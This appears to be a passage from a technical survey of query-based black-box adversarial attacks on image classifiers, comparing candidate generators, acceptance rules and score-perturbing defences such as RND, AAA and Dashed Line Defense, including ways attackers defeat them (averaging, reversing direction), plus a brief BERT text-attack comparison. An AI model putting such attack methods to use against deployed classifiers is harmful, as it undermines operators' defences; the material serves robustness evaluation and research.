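Zheng and colleagues measured transfer between 12 networks, three from each of four families, in all 144 pairings. Attacks transferred appreciably within every family, but transfer between families followed no simple rule. Among the other families, ResNets, which are convolutional, had the best transfer to and from ConvNeXts, which are also convolutional. But ConvNeXts also had good transfer to and from Swin, a family of transformers. Sharing the target's basic mechanism is therefore an unreliable basis for choosing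 a surrogate.

A surrogate's training matters at least as much as its architecture. Adversarial examples transferred extremely poorly between ordinary and adversarially trained networks. With one transfer method, the best surrogate for an adversarially trained ResNet-50 was an adversarially trained ConvNeXt rather than an ordinary ResNet-50. An ordinary surrogate may therefore be of little help in testing an adversarially trained model.

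Zheng and colleagues propose Adversarial Divergence as a better guide. It compares the distributions of perturbations that fool two networks, and in their plots it follows the transfer rates closely. But the attacker must first learn the target's distribution, and scoring each perturbation takes a query. For a black-box target, checking whether a surrogate is suitable could easily take more queries than the attack itself.

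These tests hold the training data and the objective fixed, so they don't cover a surrogate with different labels. Such a surrogate might have no output for the original class, in which case the attacker can't compute the loss whose gradient P-RGF uses.

*TransferBench* (2025) tested few-query ensemble attacks in 17 settings on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, with varied surrogate-target pairings and robust targets. The attacks generalised poorly to the harder settings, and refining them with queries added little or nothing. This needn't contradict BASES's good result on the ResNet-50. When the ensemble transfers well, the first candidate often succeeds and further queries add little, and when it transfers badly, reweighting the same surrogates may not help. Comparing BASES with a version that uses equal weights and a single query would show how much its search contributes.

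### What the query count leaves out

Computing a surrogate's gradient uses no queries, but someone has to train the surrogate first, usually on the same labelled data as the target. For ImageNet, that means more than a million labelled photographs. Someone attacking a private medical classifier, for example, may have no comparable data.

Surrogates can also require a lot of computation. If BASES uses 20 surrogates and takes 10 gradient steps to solve its inner problem, each query requires 200 gradient computations. Each gradient computation takes a forward and a backward pass through a surrogate, while the query itself takes one forward pass through the target. An outside attacker who pays per query may still save money this way. But for an evaluator who runs the target on its own hardware, the attack can take far more computation than Square Attack, even if it uses fewer queries.

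Query counts for MCG are also harder to interpret because it refines its surrogate with earlier queries. Queries made on the first images help with later ones, so the count for a late image understates how many queries the attack needed. The average can then depend on the order and number of images, which doesn't happen with Square Attack.

This does not invalidate surrogate-assisted results, but they apply to an attacker with more resources. A fair comparison with a query-only attack has to include the surrogates, their training data and the computation as well as the queries.

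### Meta Square Attack: learning the schedule

A learned generator can avoid most of the mismatch problem by learning how to search rather than which perturbation to use. *Meta-Learning the Search Distribution of Black-Box Random Search Based Adversarial Attacks* (Yatsura, Metzen and Hein, 2021) keeps Square Attack's loop and stripes but replaces the hand-designed rules for each square's size and colour with learned ones. The squares' positions are still chosen uniformly at random.

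A small neural network sets the size from two numbers: the share of the budget already used, on a logarithmic scale, and a running record of recent success,

$$R_t = \gamma R_{t-1} + (1-\gamma)\,\frac{r_t}{0.25}$$

where $r_t$ is 1 if the latest square improved the attacker's loss and 0 otherwise, and γ controls how quickly old results fade. A second network keeps such a record for each of the eight possible colours and sets their probabilities, with a minimum for each so that none drops out. Both networks have two hidden layers of ten neurons, which makes about 300 parameters in all.

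Yatsura and colleagues trained the controllers on one adversarially trained ResNet-18, using its gradients and 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. Training through a full 1,000-step attack would give very noisy gradients, so they scored each proposed square only by its immediate effect on the loss. This ignores that a square may make later ones more effective, but it worked. The resulting controller shrinks the squares over time, as the hand-made schedules do, but more slowly when many squares succeed.

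They then attacked 16 other robust CIFAR-10 models at an l∞ radius of 8/255, without using gradients. The table gives the further reduction in accuracy under attack compared with the better of two hand-made schedules, the original one and the one in AutoAttack:

| Query budget | Mean gain, in percentage points | Range over the 16 models |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 4.29 | 3.1 to 5.6 |
| 1,000 | 3.87 | 2.7 to 5.4 |
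| 2,500 | 1.63 | 0.9 to 2.1 |
| 5,000 | 0.38 | −0.1 to 1.0 |

The gain nearly vanishes at 5,000 queries, probably because even a poor schedule can reach similar results with that many. The controllers were also trained only on runs of 1,000 steps, so they have to extrapolate at larger budgets. In an ablation on one of these models, the entire gain at 500 queries came from the learned sizes, which lowered accuracy from 80.0% under the better hand-made schedule to 76.9%. At 5,000 queries the learned sizes no longer helped, and the small remaining gain came from the colours.

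On an undefended ImageNet ResNet-50 at a radius of 0.05, the pattern depends on the task:

| Query budget | Untargeted, original schedule | Untargeted, learned | Targeted, original schedule | Targeted, learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 8.8% | 2.9% | 76.9% | 67.1% |
| 1,000 | 5.1% | 0.8% | 75.1% | 52.0% |
| 2,500 | 0.2% | 0.0% | 62.5% | 27.8% |
| 5,000 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 34.4% | 12.1% |

For targeted attacks, the figures are the share of initially correctly classified images that the attack failed to move to the target class. The gain peaks at almost 35 points at 2,500 queries. A better generator seems to help most when the budget is large enough for it to succeed on many images but too small for the weaker generator to do the same.

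These ImageNet figures probably overstate the benefit of learning because the comparison omits AutoAttack's schedule, which starts with much larger squares. Yatsura and colleagues did include that schedule in tests on a robust ImageNet ResNet-50 at a radius of 4/255. Accuracy after 500 queries was 59.8% with the original schedule, 54.6% with AutoAttack's and 52.5% with the learned one, so AutoAttack's hand-designed schedule already gave most of the improvement. The remaining 2.1-point gain is uncertain because each figure has a standard error of about one point.

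The controllers transfer well. Their only inputs are elapsed time and success rates, not classes or pixels, so they still work when the number of labels changes from 10 to 100 or 1,000. On one robust CIFAR-100 model, they lowered accuracy after 500 queries to 37.8%, compared with 41.3% under the better hand-made schedule. Training them took ten million steps on the source model (ten passes over 1,000 images, with 1,000 steps each), but an evaluator can reuse them on any number of targets.

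Meta Square Attack is not among the 16 score-based attacks in BlackboxBench, so how it compares with MCG is unknown. Zheng and colleagues ran the ordinary Square Attack with first squares covering 5% of the image in every setting, although the default for CIFAR-10 is 30%. Their CIFAR-10 results may therefore understate its performance. The benchmark covers methods published up to 2023, which leaves out the reinforcement-learning and diffusion generators of 2026. MCG ranks first among the older attacks, but no comparison that broad has yet shown whether the newer generators beat it.

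## Which candidates should the attack keep?

Random search usually keeps a candidate only if it lowers the loss, and Javeri and colleagues still described this kind of hill climbing as common in 2026. Other acceptance rules let the loss rise temporarily so that the search may reach a lower value later.

| Rule | Example | Queries per decision | Can the loss rise? | Can the attack undo a change? |
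|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep only improvements | Square Attack | 1 | no | yes, if undoing it lowers the loss |
| Try one sign, then the other | SimBA | 1 or 2 | no | no |
| Always take the estimated step | NES, Bandits | 50 for NES, 2 for Bandits | yes | yes |
| Select within a population | GenAttack, CMA-ES | 1 per member | in CMA-ES, yes; for GenAttack's best member, no | yes |
| Keep worse candidates at a fixed rate | modified Square Attack | 1 | yes | yes |
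| Simulated annealing | modified Square Attack | 1 | yes, but less often as the attack cools | yes |

Whether an attack can undo a change depends on both its candidate generator and its acceptance rule. Square Attack never accepts a higher loss, but it can still remove a harmful change by placing a new square over it.

Some versions of hill climbing also accept ties, as the formula in *Random Logit Scaling* does. With exact scores, this matters mainly where the loss is flat, for instance because the probabilities round to 1 and 0. An attack that accepts ties can move across the flat region, while one that requires improvement keeps proposing changes from the same point.

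### Why SimBA levels off

SimBA keeps the first sign that lowers the loss. Comparing both signs and keeping the better one would always use two queries, and would gain nothing on a linear loss, which only one sign can lower.

Guo and colleagues use each direction only once so that steps can't cancel out or pile up. But a step that later turns out to hurt the attack stays in the image and takes up part of the radius. At the usual step size of 0.2, the cosine-wave version uses up an l2 radius of 5 in about 960 queries, and further queries can't help.

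Andriushchenko and colleagues tested this version at that radius with a budget of 10,000 queries:

| | Inception-v3 | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimBA, failures | 35.5% | 12.7% | 7.9% |
| Square Attack, failures | 7.1% | 0.7% | 0.8% |
| SimBA, average queries when successful | 651 | 582 | 452 |

The averages fit this explanation, since SimBA's successes came early and most of its query budget produced no further successes. SimBA was also slower than Square Attack on easier images, averaging 563 queries against 287 on the ResNet-50 images that SimBA, Bandits and Square Attack all solved.

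A smaller step would raise the plateau. SimBA reaches a radius $\rho$ after $\rho^2/s^2$ steps of size $s$, so the step sizes add up to $\rho^2/s$. On a linear loss, the total fall is proportional to that sum. Halving the step therefore doubles the fall SimBA can achieve within the radius, but takes four times as many steps. With a step of 0.1, the wave version would need about 3,850 queries, still well within the budget. Andriushchenko and colleagues generally ran competing attacks with the settings suggested for them, so SimBA's failure rates here may overstate the weakness of its rule.

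### Taking every estimated step

*Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2021) notes that score-based attacks commonly use projected gradient steps. The basic form accepts every step. It can recover from a bad one because the attacker estimates the gradient again at the new position, and the new estimate may point back.

Checking the loss after each step takes one more query, which is 2% more for an NES step with 50 probes and 50% more for a Bandits step with two. Bandits already makes a third query to look up the predicted class, so it could compare losses without any extra queries.

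### Keeping a population

*GenAttack* (2018) uses a genetic algorithm, which combines members of a population of candidates to produce the next generation. The attack queries the classifier on every member, then draws parents at random with probabilities equal to the softmax of their fitness (how well each one serves the attack). If three members have fitness values of 1, 0.5 and 0, their probabilities are 51%, 31% and 19%, so a worse candidate can still pass on some of its changes. The best member always survives unchanged, so the best loss never rises.

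The softmax makes GenAttack sensitive to the scale of the scores. Doubling the three fitness values changes the probabilities to 67%, 24% and 9%, although the order is the same.

The covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy (CMA-ES) avoids this problem because it uses only the ranking of the candidates, a property that *You Only Query Once* (2021) lists among its advantages. It maintains a normal distribution over perturbations instead of keeping individual candidates. It draws a batch from the distribution, ranks it by loss and moves the mean to a weighted average of the best candidates. It also adapts the distribution's width and shape to the steps that have worked so far. The new mean can have a higher loss than the old one, and later batches can move it back.

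A population-based attack makes fewer decisions per query. With 10,000 queries and batches of 25, CMA-ES updates its distribution 400 times, while Square Attack accepts or rejects almost 10,000 candidates. But each CMA-ES update uses 25 scores, so one misleading candidate has less effect.

### Keeping some worse candidates

The simplest way to let a single-candidate attack go uphill is to accept every improvement and also accept worse candidates with a fixed probability. Simulated annealing makes that probability depend on how much worse the candidate is:

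$$P(\text{accept}) = \exp\!\left(-\frac{L_{\text{new}} - L}{T}\right)$$

Here $L$ is the current loss and $L_{\text{new}}$ is the candidate's higher loss. The temperature $T$ falls as the attack proceeds. At a high temperature the attack accepts almost any candidate, and as $T$ approaches zero it accepts only candidates that lower the loss.

Fu and colleagues started at a temperature of 25 and multiplied it by 0.997 after each iteration. If the attack rejected 20 candidates in a row, they reset the temperature to 25. At 25, the attack accepts a candidate that raises the margin by 1 about 96% of the time. Without resets, the temperature takes about 1,070 iterations to fall to 1, and the attack then still accepts such a candidate 37% of the time.

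### One attack under four rules

Fu and colleagues' experiments on undefended networks are the cleanest test of acceptance rules because they changed only the rule, keeping Square Attack's generator, an l∞ radius of 0.05 and a budget of 2,500 queries. Under one of their rules, the attack starts accepting increases in the loss after 23 candidates in a row without an improvement, and switches back after the next such run.

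| Rule | WideResNet-50 | RegNet-Y | MaxViT-T |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep only improvements | 1.6% | 3.1% | 15.1% |
| Reverse after stagnation | 5.9% | 6.9% | 39.1% |
| Keep worse candidates half the time | 36.4% | 32.4% | 56.7% |
| Simulated annealing | 58.1% | 61.5% | 78.0% |

The figures are accuracy under attack, so lower values mean a stronger attack. The greedy rule, which keeps only improvements, gives the lowest accuracy on every network. The four rules also rank in the same order on all three networks in an l2 ball of radius 10 with 1,500 queries. In that setting, WideResNet-50 still classifies 8.1% of images correctly under greedy Square Attack and 69.8% under annealing.

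Fu and colleagues ran each experiment once, but with 1,000 images per network, chance is unlikely to explain gaps this large. A more serious limitation is that they tuned the three alternative rules to do well against defended networks. An attacker facing an undefended network would choose different settings, so the table can't show the best annealing could do. With a low enough starting temperature, annealing would behave almost exactly like the greedy rule.

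The annealing schedule also suits the generator poorly. Square Attack uses its large squares early, when the temperature is still so high that the attack accepts nearly every candidate. If Fu and colleagues rescaled the square sizes to their budget, as the original attack does, the squares are only about 6 pixels wide when the temperature first reaches 1, and each covers less than 0.1% of a 224 × 224 image. Cooling faster or shrinking the squares more slowly might work much better.

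### Why greed works on undefended networks

A simple model shows how quickly accepting worse candidates can become expensive. Suppose the loss is linear, every pixel value has an equally steep slope, and each query flips the sign of one randomly chosen value in a corner of the l∞ ball. Let $r$ be the share of values that already have the right sign. A flip helps with probability $1-r$ and hurts with probability $r$. If the attack accepts harmful flips with probability $p$, it stops making progress on average when

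$$1 - r = p\,r, \qquad\text{so}\qquad r = \frac{1}{1+p}$$

The loss has then fallen by a fraction $2r - 1 = (1-p)/(1+p)$ of the maximum possible reduction. The greedy rule has $p = 0$, so it eventually achieves the full reduction. With $p = 0.5$, the attack stalls at a third of the maximum. If each harmful flip raises the loss by 1, annealing at a temperature of 25 stalls at about 2%, which is hardly better than choosing signs at random.

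This matches the order of these three rules in the table. It also explains why the worse rules still succeed on many images, since an image close to a class boundary may need only a small part of the possible fall.

The model has no local traps, meaning points where every available change raises the loss even though a better point exists further away. Real networks may have them, and Fu and colleagues criticise earlier attacks for overlooking them. In their own results, however, the greedy attack fails on only 1.6% of images on WideResNet-50 and 3.1% on RegNet-Y, so a rule that escapes traps could succeed on at most that many more images. The failure rate on MaxViT-T is higher, at 15.1%, but some of those images may need more queries or have no adversarial example in the ball.

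Traps are probably rare because an image can be changed in so many directions. Even among SimBA's single-pixel directions, 73% lower the loss with one sign or the other. The attack also only has to make the loss negative, not find its minimum in the ball.

The reversing rule does little harm on the easier networks because most attacks succeed before they stagnate. The probability of 23 failures in a row is only 0.6% if one candidate in five is an improvement, but 31% if one in twenty is. On a harder network, more attacks stagnate and then throw away progress that took many queries to make.

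### Evolution strategies: evidence for populations

Results from evolution strategies seem to favour keeping a population. *Black-box adversarial attacks using Evolution Strategies* (Qiu, Custode and Iacca, 2021) compared CMA-ES, which uses a population, with the (1+1) evolution strategy, which keeps one current point and tries one new candidate at a time. On a ResNet-50 with an l∞ radius of 0.05 and 10,000 queries, CMA-ES succeeded on 99.9% of images and the (1+1) strategy on 70.7%. At a radius of 0.01, the success rates were 83.5% and 22.1%. In targeted attacks, they were 77.1% and 6.2%.

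The single-candidate method rarely succeeded unless it did so early. Its successful untargeted attacks at the larger radius averaged 88.5 queries, less than 1% of the budget. Qiu and colleagues suggest that the population explores better, but say more work is needed to confirm this.

Meunier, Atif and Teytaud (2019), in *Yet another but more efficient black-box adversarial attack*, compared the same two kinds of method and found a much smaller gap. The following results are all for untargeted attacks on Inception-v3 with the same radius and budget:

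| Attack | Tested by | What it keeps | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1+1) strategy | Qiu and colleagues | one candidate | 69.5% |
| (1+1) strategy, normal steps | Meunier and colleagues | one candidate | 92.8% |
| (1+1) strategy, Cauchy steps | Meunier and colleagues | one candidate | 97.3% |
| Square Attack | Andriushchenko and colleagues | one candidate | 99.7% |
| CMA-ES | Qiu and colleagues | a distribution | 98.9% |
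| CMA-ES | Meunier and colleagues | a distribution | 99.2% |

CMA-ES performs about equally well in both papers, while the greedy attacks range from 69.5% to 99.7%. The image samples and losses differ, but greedy acceptance alone can't explain the poor result in Qiu and colleagues' experiment, since Square Attack is just as greedy. The way an attack draws its changes appears to matter more. Cauchy steps are usually moderate but occasionally very large, which helps when an attack has to push many values to the edge of the ball.

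A (1+1) strategy may stall because of how it scales its steps. In Meunier and colleagues' version, the step size doubles after an accepted candidate and shrinks by a factor of $2^{1/4}$ after a rejected one. Four rejections cancel one acceptance, so the step size stays steady when one candidate in five is accepted. But after 40 rejections in a row, the steps are about a thousand times smaller, and the attack can barely change the image.

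Clipping could make this worse. Qiu and colleagues drew their starting values from a standard normal distribution and clipped them to ±0.05, which changes about 96% of them. If their algorithm stored the unclipped values, small steps would leave most of the image unchanged.

Meunier and colleagues also tested an attack that draws every candidate independently instead of building on earlier ones. It succeeded on 38.2% of images, compared with 92.8% for the (1+1) strategy with normal steps. Part of that gap comes from the (1+1) strategy adapting its step size, but keeping good candidates clearly matters far more than whether the attack keeps one or a population.

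The population's advantage also depends on the task. On Inception-v3, the greedy method with Cauchy steps needed a median of 63 queries and CMA-ES needed 259, so the greedy method was faster on typical images and did worse only on hard ones. When Meunier and colleagues replaced cross-entropy with a probability margin, the gap in success rate shrank from 1.9 percentage points to 0.6. In targeted attacks with 100,000 queries, CMA-ES succeeded on every image and the greedy Cauchy method on 83.2%.

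On an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, CMA-ES succeeded on 40.2% of images and the Cauchy version on 31.7%. The Parsimonious attack, which doesn't keep a population, succeeded on 42%. So an attack with a suitable generator doesn't always need a population for hard tasks.

### When a worse candidate is worth keeping

Here is a small trap, in which an attacker chooses the signs of two pixel values and can flip one per query:

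| Signs | Loss |
|---|---|
| + + | 1.0 |
| − + | 1.3 |
| + − | 1.2 |
| − − | −0.1 |

Either flip from the first row raises the loss, so an attack using the greedy rule never reaches the adversarial example in the last row. If it instead accepts worse candidates half the time, it reaches that example after six queries on average.

This works much less well on a real image. With 7,500 tile values instead of two, the next flip has a 1 in 7,500 chance of being the one needed, and the attack accepts many unrelated harmful flips in the meantime. Changing both values at once would escape the local minimum without accepting a higher loss. Square Attack's large squares can do this when the two values are close together and need the same sign.

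There is more reason to keep several candidates when the attack can't undo its choices. *Searching for a Search Method* (Yoo, Morris and colleagues, 2020) compared greedy search with beam search in attacks on text classifiers, where each word could be replaced only once. Beam search keeps the best $b$ texts at each step instead of one, and is otherwise identical. Against the language model BERT on two sets of reviews, keeping eight texts raised the success rate by 1.2 to 6.4 percentage points but took three to seven times as many queries.

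More elaborate populations didn't reliably help. On the longer reviews, a genetic algorithm used at least three times as many queries as the greedy search and succeeded less often. Yoo and colleagues also found that population methods did worse on both sets with a limited query budget. Image attacks such as Square Attack need a beam less because they can overwrite earlier changes.

Restarting can also get the attack out of a trap, without giving up the greedy rule. Andriushchenko and colleagues ran Square Attack 50 times per image on two robust handwritten-digit classifiers, and counted the attack as successful if any run worked. Each run could use up to 20,000 queries, so an image that withstood every run took a million. Accuracy fell to 88.25% on one network, close to the 88.13% achieved by the best white-box attack at the time, and to 92.58% on the other, below the previous best of 93.33%.

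An evaluator who suspects traps can run the greedy attack first, then try restarts or annealing only on the images where it fails. This keeps all of the greedy attack's successes, whereas Fu and colleagues' annealing attack lost many of them by accepting worse candidates from the start.

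## What happens to the loop when the returned scores are noisy or deliberately altered?

The standard loop relies on the assumption that the returned scores are for the exact input the attacker sent. *On the Effectiveness of Small Input Noise* (2021) identifies this as a weak point of query-based attacks, because a defender can break the assumption without retraining the classifier. The observed loss, which the attacker computes from the scores it receives, then differs from the true loss, which is based on the classifier's unaltered scores.

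Fu and colleagues distinguish two ways to create this difference. A pre-processing defence changes the input before the classifier sees it, and a post-processing defence changes the scores afterwards:

$$L_{\text{obs}}(x) = L_{\text{true}}\big(D_{\text{pre}}(x)\big) \qquad\text{or}\qquad L_{\text{obs}}(x) = D_{\text{post}}\big(L_{\text{true}}(x)\big)$$

Unlike pre-processing, which can change the predicted label, post-processing can be designed to preserve it. A defence that preserves every label also leaves every adversarial example in place. It makes these examples harder to find using scores, but the classifier is no more robust and label-only attacks work as before.

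### Noise in the acceptance test

Suppose each margin reading has an independent Gaussian error with a standard deviation of 0.05. The error in the difference between two readings then has a standard deviation of 0.05 × √2, or about 0.071. If a candidate's true margin is 0.02 lower than the current input's, the loop wrongly rejects it about 39% of the time. It wrongly accepts a candidate whose true margin is 0.02 higher just as often.

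Averaging $n$ readings of each input divides the error by $\sqrt n$. For an improvement of Δ and a single-reading error of σ, the chance of a wrong rejection is

$$P(\text{reject}) = \Phi\!\left(-\frac{\Delta\sqrt n}{\sigma\sqrt 2}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

| Readings per input | Wrong rejections, Δ = 0.02 | Inputs tested with 10,000 queries |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39% | 10,000 |
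| 4 | 29% | 2,500 |
| 25 | 8% | 400 |
| 100 | 0.2% | 100 |

Averaging 25 readings makes the test much more reliable but uses 25 times the queries. This is wasteful when improvements are large, because the test already detects an improvement of 0.2 about 99.8% of the time with single readings.

### Why a lucky reading blocks later improvements

The 39% figure is for a loop that takes a fresh reading of the current input for each comparison. The standard loop instead stores the lowest loss it has seen, which is usually low partly by luck.

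If the loop tests 100 candidates with the same true margin, the lowest reading will be about 0.125 below that margin on average. With a stored value that is too low by that amount, the loop accepts a candidate that is truly better by 0.02 only about 2% of the time, compared with 61% if it measures both margins again. The stored value becomes harder to beat as the search continues without real progress.

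Querying the current input again before each comparison removes this bias but doubles the queries per candidate. Basic gradient estimation avoids the problem because it never compares a candidate with a stored best. Noise can also push the measured margin below zero while the true margin is still positive, which would end the loop without a real adversarial example.

### Random noise on the input

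*Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* proposes RND, which adds fresh Gaussian noise to every input before classification. The defender chooses the noise width ν, usually 0.01 or 0.02 when pixel values run from 0 to 1. If the loss is roughly linear with gradient $g$, each margin reading has an error of about $\nu\|g\|_2$.

The defence depends on the ratio of ν to the width μ of the attacker's own probes. With two-sided differences and a linear loss, noise reduces the squared cosine between the estimated and true gradients by a factor of

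$$1 + \frac{\nu^2}{2\mu^2}$$

To get an equally good estimate, an attacker must multiply the number of probes by this factor. If ν = μ, the factor is only 1.5, which helps explain why NES almost never failed in the paper's test with both widths at 0.01. With the original NES width of 0.001, the same defence would require about 51 times as many probes. But wider probes are less accurate on a curved loss. On ImageNet, widening them from 0.01 to 0.05 raised NES's failure rate from 5.1% to 22.8%.

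The paper also proves that its bound on the attacker's queries grows with ν/μ. Fu and colleagues object that this is an upper bound, so its growth doesn't show that the attack must take longer. Showing that would require a lower bound.

Averaging repeated readings removes the randomness, but the result converges to a smoothed loss (the average over noisy copies of the input) rather than the true loss. The RND paper concludes that averaging has a limited effect on the defence, but later tests in *Random Logit Scaling* suggest a larger effect. With 10,000 queries on a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, Square Attack succeeded on 79.0% of images against RND with ν = 0.02. Averaging 25 readings per input raised this to 94.9%, even though the attack could then test only 400 inputs.

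More noise strengthens the defence but causes more mistakes on ordinary images. On that ResNet-18, RND reduced accuracy by 0.8 percentage points at ν = 0.01 and 3.4 points at ν = 0.02. The RND paper therefore fine-tunes the classifier on noisy images so that it tolerates more noise.

### Reshaping the margin

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Attack on Attackers*, replaced random errors with deliberately misleading ones. Their defence, AAA, divides the top-two margin into intervals of length τ and changes how the observed margin moves within each.

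The linear form reverses the slope:

$$D_{\text{lin}}(L) = 2\tau\lfloor L/\tau\rfloor + \tau - L$$

The sine form adds a wave to the true margin, where $c$ is the midpoint of the interval and α is usually 0.7:

$$D_{\sin}(L) = L - \alpha\tau\sin\!\big(2\pi(L-c)/\tau\big)$$

With τ = 6, the linear form turns a true margin of 5 into 1 and a true margin of 1 into 5, so a greedy attack moves away from the class boundary. Under the sine form, an attack that reduces the true margin in small steps from 6 gets stuck at 4.28, where the observed margin is 0.19. To find a lower observed margin without leaving the ball, it would have to reduce the true margin almost to zero in one step.

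AAA then adjusts the logits so that the observed margin matches this curve and the top class's confidence is close to a calibrated value. A classifier is calibrated if, for example, it is right on 80% of the inputs to which it gives 80% confidence. The adjustment takes 100 optimisation steps over the logits, and there are far fewer logits than network parameters.

AAA kept a WideResNet-28 at 80.59% accuracy under Square Attack on CIFAR-10, with a radius of 8/255 and 2,500 queries. Adversarial training, the best earlier defence in the comparison, reached 67.44%. Chen, Huang and colleagues recognised that an attacker could defeat the linear form by reversing direction, and proposed the sine form partly to prevent this.

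AAA-sine doesn't stop an attacker who switches direction whenever progress stops. Its sine curve alternately falls and rises, and the attacker can follow each stretch in the appropriate direction. Fu and colleagues and *Random Logit Scaling* both propose this reversing rule. When *Random Logit Scaling* tested it on a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, the rule raised Square Attack's success against AAA-sine from 45.8% to 81.4%, but successful attacks averaged 2,946 queries instead of 115.

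### Dashed Line Defense

Fu and colleagues designed Dashed Line Defense (DLD), presented at AISTATS 2026, to remove those continuous stretches. Let $b = \tau\lfloor L/\tau\rfloor$ be the bottom of the current interval and $u = L-b$ the distance above it. The defence switches between two lines:

$$L_{\text{high}} = b + h\tau + (1-h)u \qquad\qquad L_{\text{low}} = b + h\tau - hu$$

As the true margin falls, the upper line falls and the lower line rises. With the paper's settings, τ = 6 and h = 0.3, the defence switches between the two lines every 0.12 units of true margin. The observed margins below show the effect within one interval.

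| True margin | AAA, linear | AAA, sine | DLD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.0 | 1.0 | 1.36 | 0.30 |
| 4.9 | 1.1 | 1.06 | 5.23 |
| 4.0 | 2.0 | 0.36 | 0.60 |
| 2.0 | 4.0 | 5.64 | 3.20 |
| 1.0 | 5.0 | 4.64 | 2.50 |
| 0.2 | 5.8 | 1.07 | 1.74 |

Once a greedy attack stores the DLD reading of 0.30, every better candidate in the interval appears worse unless it already fools the classifier. If the attack reverses direction, it gets stuck on the upper line instead.

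### Acceptance rules against defended networks

Fu and colleagues tested these defences with the same four versions of Square Attack, radius and query budget that they used on undefended networks. These are the accuracies under attack on WideResNet-50:

| Rule | RND, ν = 0.02 | AAA, linear | AAA, sine | DLD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep only improvements | 53.3% | 73.4% | 52.4% | 72.3% |
| Keep worse candidates half the time | 53.1% | 70.8% | 55.8% | 64.8% |
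| Simulated annealing | 56.2% | 61.9% | 55.9% | 60.9% |
| Reverse after stagnation | 55.7% | 22.2% | 36.8% | 71.9% |

The linear form of AAA performs best under the standard rule but is the weakest defence in the table once the attacker can reverse direction. The sine form falls from 52.4% under the standard rule to 36.8% under its worst rule. DLD falls from 72.3% to 60.9%, which is still the highest worst-case result. It also has the highest worst-case results on RegNet-Y (66.3%) and MaxViT-T (81.4%).

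These worst cases cover only four rules. The annealing attack that produces DLD's lowest figure is weak, leaving 58.1% accuracy even without a defence, so a better-tuned attack might reduce DLD's accuracy well below 60.9%. The results for RND also omit averaging, the obvious way to adapt to random noise.

Fu and colleagues describe DLD's worst-case result as a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither side could do better by changing its choice alone. Their results contradict this, because the defender would do slightly better against annealing by switching to linear AAA on all three networks. The gaps are only 0.8 to 2.2 points and come from single runs. The evidence supports the narrower claim that DLD has the best worst case among the tested combinations.

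### Why the Dashed Line theorem fails to predict the results

Fu and colleagues prove a bound for a randomised version of DLD, which picks the upper line with probability $p$ on each query. Even with unlimited queries, the standard attack's success probability is at most

$$p^{\left\lfloor(\tau-\varepsilon)/\varepsilon\right\rfloor}$$

ε is a limit on how much the true loss can change in one step, not the radius of the perturbation ball. The proof is based on the number of steps the attack needs to cross an interval. If the attack accepts an input on the lower line, it becomes trapped, so every input accepted before the last step must fall on the upper line.

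With $p = 0.5$, τ = 6 and ε = 0.5, the bound is $0.5^{11}$, or about 0.0005, so fewer than one success would be expected in 1,000 images. But the standard attack succeeded on 29.8% of images against WideResNet-50 with randomised DLD and on 27.7% with the deterministic version.

The most likely reason is that the loss changes by much more than 0.5 in one step. The theorem assumes that the generator makes limited changes and that the network's scores respond only slightly to them. Square Attack starts with large squares rather than small local steps, and it often succeeds within a dozen queries on an undefended ResNet-50.

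Raising ε to allow for such jumps quickly weakens the guarantee. At ε = 2 the bound is 25%, at ε = 3 it is 50%, and above 3 it gives no protection. Fu and colleagues call the assumption about the network reasonable because a verification method exists, but they don't report applying that method to their three networks.

The theorem also assumes that the original image has a true margin of at least τ, in this case 6 logits, but the experiment required only that the image be classified correctly. If an image starts with a margin of 1 logit, the attack has to reduce the margin much less, and the bound doesn't apply.

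The deterministic version departs further from the proof, which requires independent random choices. Fu and colleagues show that deterministic DLD uses the upper line about half the time over the ImageNet validation set, but that overall frequency doesn't make successive choices within one attack independent. The lack of independence can't be the main explanation for the failure to match the bound, since the randomised version also failed to match it.

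Fu and colleagues recommend the deterministic version because repeated queries to the randomised one reveal both lines. They calculate that this takes five queries on average when $p = 0.5$, but the correct figure is three, the same as the average number of flips needed to see both sides of a fair coin.

### Random Logit Scaling

*Random Logit Scaling*, from July 2026, multiplies all the logits by a new random factor $m$ on each query. It draws $m$ uniformly from a positive range, such as 0.5 to 10 or 0.5 to 1,000. The defence doesn't change the class order, so every predicted label stays the same. The observed logit margin becomes $m$ times the true margin.

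Suppose each returned margin is multiplied by a random factor between 0.5 and 10, and a candidate's true margin is 20% lower than the current input's. Even if the loop takes a fresh reading of both inputs, it wrongly rejects the candidate about 39% of the time. If it reuses a stored reading of the current input instead, an unusually small factor in that reading makes later improvements much harder to recognise.

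The paper tested several attacks with 10,000 queries and an l∞ radius of 0.05. Success rates on a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 were as follows:

| Defence | NES | Bandits | Square Attack | SignHunter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.5% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| RND, ν = 0.01 | 96.3% | 46.6% | 89.8% | 73.7% |
| Scaling by 0.5 to 10 | 79.4% | 25.7% | 59.9% | 18.8% |
| Scaling by 0.5 to 1,000 | 73.0% | 1.6% | 43.1% | 17.9% |

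NES is far slower than Square Attack on the undefended network but succeeds more often against this defence, so a test with Square Attack alone would overstate the protection. NES combines 30 samples before each step and doesn't hold on to a best score that was only due to noise. Not every attack that estimates gradients is this robust. Bandits uses only two queries per estimate and carries the result forward, so one very large factor could disrupt many later steps.

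On an ImageNet ResNet-50, the wider range reduced Square Attack's success rate from 100% to 48.5%. The successful attacks averaged only 14 queries, which suggests the attack either finds a large early improvement or gets stuck.

The adaptive attack queries each input $k$ times and averages the returned scores. Against factors from 0.5 to 10 on the ResNet-18, its success rate was 55.5% with $k = 10$, 62.5% with $k = 25$ and 74.1% with $k = 100$. At $k = 100$, a budget of 10,000 queries allows the attack to test only 100 inputs (the paper mistakenly gives 500), but the more accurate scores more than made up for the shorter search.

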